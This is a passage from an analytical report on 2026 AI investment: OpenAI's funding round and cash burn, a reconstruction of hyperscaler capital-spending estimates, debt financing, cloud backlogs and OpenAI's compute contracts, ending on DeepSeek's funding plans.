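That is slower than the third quarter's 50%, so the forecast isn't absurd, but it leaves little room for a slowdown. OpenAI's forecasting record is also mixed. Its expected revenue for 2026 is about 16% above an earlier forecast, but Landymore recounts that in September it told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before.

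Annualised revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would be taking in about $4.2 billion a month, which fits a third quarter of $10 billion in which sales were rising. The earlier indication of almost $70 billion would have meant about $5.8 billion a month, well above even the fourth-quarter forecast, which averages $4.3 billion a month. The earlier figure was far too high, and investors learned this just as OpenAI was opening the round.

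According to Kitson, OpenAI also irritated some backers by presenting the lower valuation as a benefit, and critics doubted its non-binding spending commitments. In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter, that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled and that nearly 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users were paying customers.

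The price explains more of the shortfall than the other causes do. It explains why investors would buy Anthropic's shares but not OpenAI's, and why the extra weeks raised so little. Two investors think OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to wait for the IPO, because shares bought now would lose value before they were easy to sell. The market's fall probably determined how much OpenAI had raised by the October deadline, and Anthropic's listing made the high price harder to justify.

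It is not yet clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic will do better in the long run. Anthropic's lead in revenue is recent, and the Financial Times thought it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

### OpenAI's cash, and how much it needs the round

OpenAI may have raised only $20 billion, a few months after raising $122 billion, because it needed less. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to both 杨 and 中财网's *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (2026). That is several times the size of the October round, and it does not include the $11 billion that arrived in November. The two articles probably draw on the same report, so they count as one source.

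OpenAI is spending that cash faster than it planned. In February it forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. It now expects to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in, not counting money from investors or lenders. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so almost all of the $45 billion falls in the remaining three quarters. The main causes are purchases of computing power, under contracts that OpenAI expected to cost about $750 billion through 2030, and work on hardware, including its own AI chip and a consumer device.

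Operating loss differs from cash burn. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or $2.35 of costs for every dollar of sales. Some of those costs were shares given to employees, which reduce reported profit but use no cash. Cash burn includes payments for equipment that the accounts will spread over later years. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the same quarter but positive cash flow of $2.6 billion.

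OpenAI could manage without the new round for the next year or so. If it burns $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, about half of what it expects to burn after March, it would start 2027 with more than $80 billion. After burning another $40 billion, it would end that year with more than $40 billion. At the 2026 rate of spending, the full $20 billion from the autumn round would cover about five months, and the missing $9 billion would cover a little over two.

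OpenAI needs much more money over the longer term. Dina writes that in a July presentation OpenAI projected total free cash flow of minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Even after spending everything it now has, it would therefore need well over $100 billion more by the end of 2030. A $20 billion round would cover only a small part of that. Most of the money would have to come from the IPO and from lenders, and borrowing is expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. Kitson is right that OpenAI depends on a constant inflow of capital, but its cash balance makes the need less urgent than one would think from its monthly losses.

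That may also explain why OpenAI cut the size of the round at the end of October but kept the price. A lower price would have diluted existing owners only slightly more. Selling $20 billion of shares at a $1 trillion valuation means giving up 2% of the company, compared with 1.6% at $1.25 trillion. But it would have reduced the value of employees' shares and set a lower starting point for the IPO, where OpenAI will probably need to raise far more. With more than $100 billion in the bank, OpenAI could leave the round unfilled for a while and wait for investors to accept its price.

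## The $729 billion estimate and other counts of the same spending

ICICI Bank Research's $729 billion estimate is probably too low, because the companies it covers expect to spend about that much even without counting Oracle's spending. How, when and why ICICI made the estimate could not be examined, so the best test is to rebuild it from the companies' own forecasts and results.

### Rebuilding the total

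Charles Fitzgerald tracks this spending on the blog Platformonomics and collects each company's guidance as it changes. The table combines the guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) with spending from July to September. Amazon's quarterly figure is the remainder after subtracting the other three companies' spending from published totals for all four.

| Company | Guidance for 2026, January ($ billion) | July | October | Spent July–September |
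|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | roughly 75–80 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Four together | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | about 210 |

The midpoint of the October range is $730 billion, so ICICI's figure is almost exactly right for four companies but leaves no spending for the fifth.

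Actual spending supports a similar total. By the end of September the four companies had spent more than $515 billion. If they spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total will be about $725 billion. But Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in an Indian newspaper, puts their fourth-quarter guidance at $232 billion, which would bring the total to almost $750 billion. That is slightly above the top of Fitzgerald's range, perhaps because the two sources count Microsoft's leases differently.

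Oracle's spending is harder to pin down. In February the credit analysts Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, put its capex at 86% of its sales, by far the highest ratio of the five. Oracle sells well over $50 billion of software and computing a year, so 86% means at least $43 billion. Adding that to the other four gives:

720 + 43 = $763 billion, to 740 + 43 = $783 billion

On this count ICICI's estimate is $34–54 billion too low, or about 4–7%, and the gap may be larger. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that five technology giants would spend as much as $828 billion in 2026. If four of them are the companies in the table, spending at the top of their ranges, the fifth would spend $88 billion. The fifth is most likely Oracle, and $88 billion would be about twice the minimum used for Oracle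 here.

ICICI's estimate is probably too low by $34 billion or more, which is about as much as DeepSeek's $15 billion round and OpenAI's $20 billion round combined. An error of this size hardly affects a comparison between the estimate and either round.

### What the October results changed

Microsoft spent about $45.2 billion between July and September, against a plan of about $50 billion. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) attributes the shortfall to other companies' late delivery of computing capacity that Microsoft had arranged to use, not to a decision to invest less. Microsoft then cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. The cut is about the same size as the quarter's shortfall, so Microsoft apparently does not expect to catch up by December.

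Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Amazon and Alphabet kept their forecasts. As a result, the combined range barely moved, with its lower end staying at $720 billion and its upper end falling by $5 billion.

Alphabet may find its forecast hard to meet. Its capex has risen every quarter since the third quarter of 2025, from $24.0 billion to $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company has to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December to reach its guidance. That means a rise of 23–42% in one quarter. The last two quarterly rises were 26% and 14%, so the bottom of the range looks achievable and the top looks ambitious. If Alphabet has delays like Microsoft's, some of its spending will move into 2027.

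The four companies' total spending in the third quarter was 22% higher than in the second quarter and 84% higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that they spent 84% as much in those three months as in all of 2024.

### Old forecasts

ICICI's figure may be low because it rests on old forecasts. Estimates for 2026 have risen repeatedly. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) gave a widely shared forecast of more than $600 billion for the same five companies. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) reports that the companies had committed to $660–690 billion by 12 February. Chalfin and Pugh had already raised their own estimate for the top five to about $750 billion on 9 February.

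By the start of May the figure in circulation was about $700 billion, as in Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*. In early July Bordoloi (2026), in *$725 Billion Down, Trillions To Go*, gave $725 billion for the four companies without Oracle. That number appears to be the sum of the most each company then expected to spend. Bordoloi lists Amazon at $200 billion, Microsoft near $190 billion and Meta at $145 billion. Alphabet's guidance at the time went up to $190 billion, according to S&P Global (2026):

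200 + 190 + 145 + 190 = $725 billion

Later that month Alphabet raised its range by $15 billion, and Fitzgerald's table shows Amazon at $220 billion. The same table shows Microsoft at $175 billion, which is lower than Bordoloi's figure, so the total for the four companies hardly changed.

An estimate of $729 billion for all five companies would have been reasonable in the spring of 2026 but was out of date by late July.

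### Financial years

Another explanation is that ICICI added up the companies' spending by financial year instead of calendar year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year, but Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Oracle's financial year 2026 ran from June 2025 to May 2026, so seven of its twelve months fell in 2025.

This matters a great deal when spending is growing quickly. Suppose a company's spending doubles every year at a steady pace. A financial year that ends in May covers a period seven months earlier than the calendar year, and the spending in it is only two-thirds as large:

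1 ÷ 2^(7/12) = 0.67

Microsoft's $170 billion almost certainly covers calendar 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter of the financial year that began in July. If the $170 billion were for that financial year, about $125 billion would remain for the other three quarters. Spending would then have to fall to under $42 billion a quarter, and nobody is forecasting a decline.

Financial years could account for the whole gap. The midpoints of the October guidance for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta add up to $560 billion, which leaves $169 billion of ICICI's total for Microsoft and Oracle. Ehsan reports that Microsoft's capex was growing by 84% a year in early 2026. At that rate, its spending in the year to June would have been lower than in the calendar year by a factor of the square root of 1.84:

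170 ÷ 1.36 = $125 billion

That leaves $44 billion for Oracle, very close to the minimum estimated above from its sales. The match does not prove that ICICI used financial years, because a mixture of older forecasts could produce the same total. Either way, the figure is too low for calendar year 2026.

### Leases and advance payments

Companies also count capex differently, particularly when they lease equipment. Under a finance lease, which works much like buying in instalments, a company uses an asset for most of its life and records it in its accounts almost as if it owned it. Microsoft includes finance leases in the $45.2 billion it reported for the third quarter. Amazon's $220 billion is cash capex, and Alphabet's figure is the cash it paid for property and equipment. Adding these figures together therefore mixes cash already spent with assets that a company will pay for over many years.

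The timing of finance leases probably contributed to Microsoft's October shortfall. A company normally records a finance lease when it can start using the asset, so if another firm finishes a data centre three months late, Microsoft's reported capex for the quarter can be lower even if its plans have not changed.

Broader definitions of capital spending give higher totals. In July, the data company FactSet estimated the US hyperscalers' 2026 capex at about $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' advance payments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). These items may account for part of the roughly $70 billion gap between FactSet's estimate and ICICI's.

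Leases can also cause double counting. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre and Microsoft takes it on a finance lease. The developer reports $10 billion of capex, and Microsoft may report a similar sum for the same building. This has little effect on a total for five companies that mostly lease from firms outside the group, but it inflates wider counts that include the developers.

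### How much of the spending is for AI

The $729 billion includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's capex covers warehouses and delivery equipment, for example, and all five companies also need data centres for ordinary computing. IEEE ComSoc estimated in December 2025 that about 75% of the five companies' 2026 spending would go directly to AI infrastructure. That share of ICICI's total is about $547 billion.

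Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) instead treats hyperscaler spending in 2022, before the AI boom, as the normal level and attributes everything above it to AI. Vanguard puts hyperscaler capex at $159 billion in 2022. Subtracting that from $729 billion leaves $570 billion, or 78% of the total.

The two methods give similar estimates, though neither measures AI spending directly. Goldman's method will overstate AI spending if the companies' other businesses have also needed more buildings and servers since 2022. It could also understate AI spending, because the companies may now spend on AI some of what they used to spend on ordinary computing.

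### Other totals for 2026

Goldman Sachs cites an August consensus among analysts of $794 billion for US hyperscalers, often rounded to $800 billion. If this covers ICICI's five companies, subtracting the October guidance for the other four would leave $54–74 billion for Oracle. That is above the minimum of $43 billion but plausible for a company that is building quickly, so the consensus is probably a better estimate than ICICI's, although analysts may not all treat leases the same way.

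The highest company total comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. On 14 October it forecast $957 billion for nine companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The nine are the five that ICICI counts plus the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

| Source | Date | What it covers | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 |
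|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | February 2026 | ICICI's five companies | 660–690 | not given |
| Fitzgerald | October 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | 720–740 | not given |
| ICICI Bank Research | not known | the same four and Oracle | 729 | above $1 trillion |
| Chalfin and Pugh | February 2026 | top five hyperscalers | about 750 | not given |
| Vanguard | not known | hyperscalers, not named | 777 | about $1.1 trillion |
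| Goldman Sachs, citing consensus | August 2026 | US hyperscalers | 794 | not given |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | October 2026 | five technology giants | up to 828 | not given |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | October 2026 | ICICI's five and four Chinese companies | 957 | above $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, own estimate | August 2026 | AI investment worldwide | about 1,000 | not given in dollars |

The extra companies may not explain all of TrendForce's higher total. TrendForce expects spending to rise 106% in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. Its totals exceed Vanguard's by $49 billion in 2025 and $180 billion in 2026. If Vanguard covers the five US companies, the four Chinese ones would have to increase their spending almost fourfold in a year to account for the whole difference. TrendForce probably also counts the US companies' spending more broadly.

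Goldman Sachs' own estimate of about $1 trillion counts the hyperscalers' spending above its 2022 level, plus AI investment by other listed companies, important private companies and companies outside the US. It also excludes finance leases where possible. Of the total, $581 billion is invested in the US. By this count, the consensus figure of $794 billion understates AI investment worldwide by about $200 billion and overstates it in the US by a similar amount.

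Goldman's economists acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind this estimate are hard to verify. They checked it against the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out and, separately, against government and trade statistics. Both checks also gave about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US. This makes the estimate's general size more believable, but it does little to show whether $729 billion or $794 billion is the better figure for the five companies.

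A range of about $765–830 billion fits the evidence from October better than $729 billion for the calendar-year capex of the five companies ICICI counts. The lower end assumes that Oracle spends little more than $43 billion, and the upper end is Quiroz-Gutierrez's maximum.

### Forecasts for 2027

Spending would have to grow 37% from ICICI's $729 billion to pass $1 trillion in 2027, or 28–31% from the rebuilt total of $763–783 billion. Either rate would be much slower than 2026's growth of 87%, according to Vanguard's figures.

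The forecast looks cautious given the pace of spending at the end of 2026. If the four companies spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter, as Business Standard reports, and hold that quarterly level throughout 2027, they will spend $928 billion that year. Adding $43 billion for Oracle would bring the total to $971 billion. If the four reach only the bottom of their annual guidance, they will spend about $205 billion in the fourth quarter. Repeating that for a year and adding Oracle gives $863 billion, and the group would need to spend another 16% to pass $1 trillion.

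The companies say they will keep increasing their spending. Amazon expects its 2027 capex to be significantly higher than the $220 billion planned for 2026, and Alphabet said in July that its capex would rise further. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. These commitments are spread over many years, but they suggest that Alphabet does not plan to stop spending soon.

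Other forecasts for 2027 are higher than ICICI's threshold:

- Vanguard's $1.1 trillion implies growth of about 42%.
- TrendForce expects its nine companies to increase spending by 60%, to more than $1.5 trillion. It had previously expected 50%. The same 60% applied to ICICI's base would give about $1.17 trillion for the five US companies.
- Yicai reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, apparently for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone. That would mean growth of nearly 80%. Yicai attributes the figure to no particular forecaster, so it deserves less weight than the others.
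- Goldman Sachs expects AI investment worldwide to rise from 0.9% of global economic output in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, an increase of roughly 45% before allowing for growth in the economy itself.

Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. The forecast for 2026 was more than $600 billion, and eight months later the consensus was $794 billion. Just before Alphabet raised its guidance to $195–205 billion in July, analysts expected it to spend $187.8 billion. Goldman's US strategists think the consensus for 2027 is also too low. Its economists found no sign of an imminent slowdown in early indicators such as chip-equipment imports in Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips.

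Spending could fall short this time. Microsoft's delays show that companies cannot always buy capacity on schedule, and the sell-off after the October results gave managers a reason to be more careful. But the five companies are already spending so much each quarter that neither delays nor caution would easily keep their total below $1 trillion.

Higher prices account for part of the expected growth. TrendForce forecasts that revenue from AI servers will rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped will rise by almost 36%. Revenue per server would therefore increase by about 41%:

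(920 ÷ 479) ÷ 1.36 = 1.41

Some of that increase reflects more powerful machines, since buyers are moving to complete racks with many chips. TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory. The wider server market shows a similar pattern, with revenue growing by 52% and the number of servers sold by 15.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC.

Dell's results show less of a price effect. Its revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July, which the company attributed mainly to selling more of them. But one manufacturer's past quarter is limited evidence about prices in 2027. If TrendForce is right about shortages, a 37% rise in capex would buy noticeably less than 37% more equipment of the same kind.

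In forecasts beyond 2027, the rapid growth ends. Vanguard's series stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2028 to 2030. Goldman Sachs has projected that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $5.3 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to Bordoloi. Subtracting roughly $1.1–1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 combined leaves a little over $1 trillion a year for 2027 to 2030. If the four companies repeated their planned fourth-quarter spending in every quarter of 2027, they would spend $928 billion that year, and Goldman's total would leave little room for growth after that.

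## How the US companies pay, and what AI companies pay them

The hyperscalers pay for most of their capital spending with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing (renting computers to other firms). In May 2026 the investment bank Jefferies projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would take 92% of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain*.

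### Free cash flow and borrowing

Jefferies' 92% now looks low. Between July and September, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $1.39 on capex for every dollar their operations brought in. The free cash flow figures below come from Yicai, and the bond sales from Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 ($ billion) | Bonds sold in 2026, to late November ($ billion) |
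|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | about 99 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | about 80 |
| Meta | −2.1 | 25 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | none |
| Oracle | no comparable figure | 25 |

The first four add up to minus $26 billion for the quarter. Their total for the 12 months to September was still positive, at $62.4 billion, but Fitzgerald puts the figure a year earlier at $209.1 billion. Some of the fall is temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine during the quarter and built up a stock of its own AI chips for sale. But Microsoft's figure would have been lower if its suppliers had delivered on time.

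Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. The credit rating agency S&P also expects a recovery around 2029.

None of these companies is about to run out of money. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities after its bad quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But they now need lenders more than they did before. The bond sales in the table total about $229 billion, nearly a third of ICICI's capex estimate, though some of that money may have repaid older debt.

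The cloud giants and the smaller companies that build data centres together sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). All AI-related borrowing, including loans and private debt, reached $599 billion by late November, compared with $226 billion in the whole of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). A Federal Reserve measure with different rules is above $680 billion.

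In about a week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise over $131 billion more through debt and new shares, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

Brill considers the debt manageable because earnings have grown almost as much. Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and the gradual cost of long-lived assets) has risen by $323 billion. The comparison favors the companies more than it seems to, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of the servers that the debt is paying for. Invesco may also hold these companies' bonds. Still, investors have so far demanded little extra interest from financially strong companies, which suggests they broadly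 agree with Brill.

Some of the financing does not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its share is about $8 billion, and other investors provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta will pay rent once the buildings are ready, in 2028 and 2029. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees of this general kind. Most of the payments are years away, so the figure cannot be compared with one year's capex.

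### From an investor's dollar to a hyperscaler's revenue

AI companies are among the customers whose payments are supposed to cover this spending. Oracle and OpenAI show how the money moves:

1. OpenAI raises money from investors.
2. OpenAI signs a contract to rent computing power from Oracle for several years. Oracle adds the promised payments to its backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but Oracle has not yet earned. (Accountants call this "remaining performance obligations".)
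3. Oracle shows the backlog to lenders and shareholders, raises money from them and buys chips and buildings. This purchase is the capex.
4. OpenAI uses the computers and pays for them, partly with its customers' money and partly with its investors'. Oracle records the payments as revenue.
5. The higher revenue, and whatever is left of the backlog, help Oracle to justify building more.

Barclays estimated that for every $100 model developers earn, $35–40 goes to the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google for inference (running finished models for customers), according to 每经网's *报告称云巨头吃掉AI公司近四成收入* (2026). The cloud businesses keep $10–20 of that as operating profit. If OpenAI is typical, it would pay them $12–14 billion out of its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion. These figures exclude payments to Oracle and the cost of training new models. Investors fund much of that training,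 which earns nothing until customers use the models.

Some of that money comes from OpenAI's own suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $11.7 billion in OpenAI and owned about 27% of it at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026). When Amazon invests a dollar in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports a dollar of new cloud revenue, though no outside customer has paid. This revenue is poor evidence of demand, although OpenAI may use the computers to earn money from others.

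### What OpenAI has contracted for

OpenAI had signed contracts for $730.4 billion of computing power by mid-November, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tracker built from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including those that only set a maximum, so the total is an upper estimate of what OpenAI will pay.

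| Supplier | Size ($ billion) | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300 | not disclosed |
| Microsoft | 250 | not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | 42.4 | in part |
| Others, including Amazon | about 138 | not disclosed |

The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). It averages $60 billion a year, almost as much as Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in its last financial year. That is far more than OpenAI's revenue this year, so payments presumably start low and rise as Oracle finishes each site. At the average rate, the $20 billion that OpenAI is seeking would cover four months of payments to Oracle.

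OpenAI's undisclosed cancellation terms matter more than the exact total. Anthropic had to publish its terms before listing, and $441.7 billion of its contracts are marked as non-cancellable. OpenAI has no public filing yet, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730 billion it could cancel. Its IPO documents should show this.

OpenAI is still signing contracts. In mid-November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). The industry often measures data centres by how much electrical power they can draw, in megawatts.

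On 20 November Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract. It had just raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), and was also counting on credit from its suppliers. "Fully funded" means that Oracle can pay to build the data centres, not that OpenAI can pay to use them. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until at least December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year starts.

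### Why the sums overlap

Adding OpenAI's funding round to Oracle's capital spending can count the same data centre twice. Suppose Oracle spends its $20 billion on building a data centre, and OpenAI raises its target of $20 billion and spends it on renting that data centre over the next few years. The two figures add up to $40 billion, but the data centre cost only $20 billion to build.

Only part of a round overlaps in this way. OpenAI's spending on wages, on its own chips and on rent to companies outside ICICI's five, such as CoreWeave, does not appear in the five companies' capex. The overlap cannot be calculated without a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, but it is probably a large share, given the size of OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

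The same arrangement lets OpenAI use more computing power than its fundraising suggests. A company that buys its own data centre needs the full price at the start, whereas OpenAI's suppliers provide that money and OpenAI pays them as it uses the machines. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, is nearly complete, and OpenAI has already trained a model there without raising the construction cost itself. OpenAI's contracts are worth about 36 times the $20 billion target and roughly four times what it had raised from investors by September. But much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet, and OpenAI will eventually have to pay for what it uses.

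### How much the clouds depend on AI companies

AI companies account for a small part of cloud providers' current revenue but a much larger part of the revenue customers have promised them. About 85% of hyperscalers' cloud revenue was still unrelated to AI in August, according to Business Today's *The AI reality check* (2026).

Microsoft's figures point the same way. Its cloud business took in $214 billion in the year to June, nearly 90% of it from customers other than the leading model developers, according to techstock01, in *Microsoft*. That leaves a little over $21 billion from the developers. An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, as Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports. If nearly all of the $21 billion came from OpenAI:

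21.4 ÷ 0.7 = about $31 billion of AI revenue, or 14% of the total

So about 86% of Microsoft's cloud revenue would be unrelated to AI, compared with 85% for the whole group. Both shares would probably be lower for rented computing alone, because Microsoft's cloud figure includes subscriptions to its office software.

The backlog is another matter. Microsoft's jumped from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract, and reached $678 billion by June, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. Without OpenAI it would have grown by 25% over the year, techstock01 writes. The whole backlog was $368 billion in June 2025, so customers other than OpenAI can account for no more than $460 billion of it now:

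678 − (368 × 1.25) = $218 billion

OpenAI's share is therefore at least 32%. Oracle depends on OpenAI more heavily. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August, and the OpenAI contract could be as much as 45% of that. Across the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire tracks.

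Investors seem aware of this. On 8 October, after news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was lower than expected, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% and Oracle's by 6%.

A backlog can also take many years to become revenue. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is building data centres for OpenAI, reports a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within two years. Microsoft's backlog, with an average length of 2.3 years, should become revenue much sooner. All of the growth in Microsoft's backlog in the quarter to June came from customers other than the leading model developers, which is a good sign for demand outside the AI industry.

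### Will the spending pay?

Cloud sales are the best evidence that it will. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose year on year by 39% at Amazon's AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, although Google's figure includes sales of its own chips. AWS and Google Cloud kept 36–39% of their revenue as operating profit. Microsoft expects Azure to grow slightly faster next quarter. Demand for the model developers' services looks healthy too. Barclays estimates that their profit margin on paid inference has risen from a little over 10% in 2025 to 50–65% or more this year, though it expects margins to fall as competition increases.

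Amazon's managers believe AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching that from the current $184 billion would require growth of 40% a year over five years, or 18% a year over ten. The optimistic case therefore assumes that growth stays close to today's rate for several years, and that more and more of it comes from customers other than a few AI companies.

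The research firm Gartner doubts that revenue will be large enough. It expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*). The owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that investment, its financing and a 12% return, but Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. It warns that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets, which means lowering the value recorded in their accounts.

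The $3.6 trillion would not even repay the $7 trillion invested, so there would be a gap even without the 12% return. The 2030 deadline is more questionable, because Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. Equipment bought in 2029 would therefore have most of its working life left when Gartner's calculation ends. Gartner also extends the calculation to 2032 and still finds that companies would not earn 12%, with more than $4 trillion at risk. But it assumes that they keep investing at the current pace. If revenue fell as far short as Gartner expects, they would surely cut their spending well before 2030, and the write-downs would be smaller.

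The consulting firm Bain calculates that the AI industry needs $6 trillion of yearly revenue by 2031 to justify the capital going into data centres, according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026). It expects infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year by then, so it in effect assumes the industry can spend about a quarter of its revenue on infrastructure. Bain thinks much of that revenue would have to come from new products, because making existing workers more productive would not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. The $6 trillion is more than 50 times that, though the two companies are only part of the market.

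A smaller calculation tests 2026 alone. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion this year. A 12% return on that, before tax, is $71 billion of extra operating profit a year. If the clouds keep 37% of revenue as profit, they need:

71 ÷ 0.37 = about $190 billion of extra yearly revenue

That is 43% more than the combined annual revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, which is now $440 billion. Their revenue grew by about 55% in the past year, so this year's spending could plausibly pay for itself if that growth continues. This generously assumes that all the growth comes from new equipment. The same would have to be true in 2027, when spending will be higher, and some of the revenue will come from AI companies that are paying with their investors' money.

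Another risk, according to Jefferies, is that cheap open models from China could lower what customers are willing to pay for AI just as cloud companies are trying to earn back their spending (ServerNews' *Jefferies*, 2026). The cloud companies have some protection because they could also rent out computers to run those models. OpenAI has much less, and the cloud companies are relying on it to pay for a large part of what they are building.

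## What DeepSeek's money can buy, and what Chinese cloud companies spend

DeepSeek's 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) would buy about a fifth as many of Nvidia's B300 servers in China as in the United States. US rules bar the sale of these servers to Chinese companies without a licence, so buyers in China depend on smugglers and brokers. DeepSeek can get more out of the money with Chinese chips and with models that need less computing power, but neither fully makes up for the price difference.

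### Plans for the money

DeepSeek has not published a budget. Shanghai Securities News, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the money would fund model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Computing is the priority, and DeepSeek is reportedly building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

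DeepSeek will spend a much smaller share on staff. In September it advertised about 150 jobs, mainly for senior engineers. If each job cost 3 million yuan a year, an invented and fairly generous figure, the total would be 450 million yuan a year, less than half a percent of the round.

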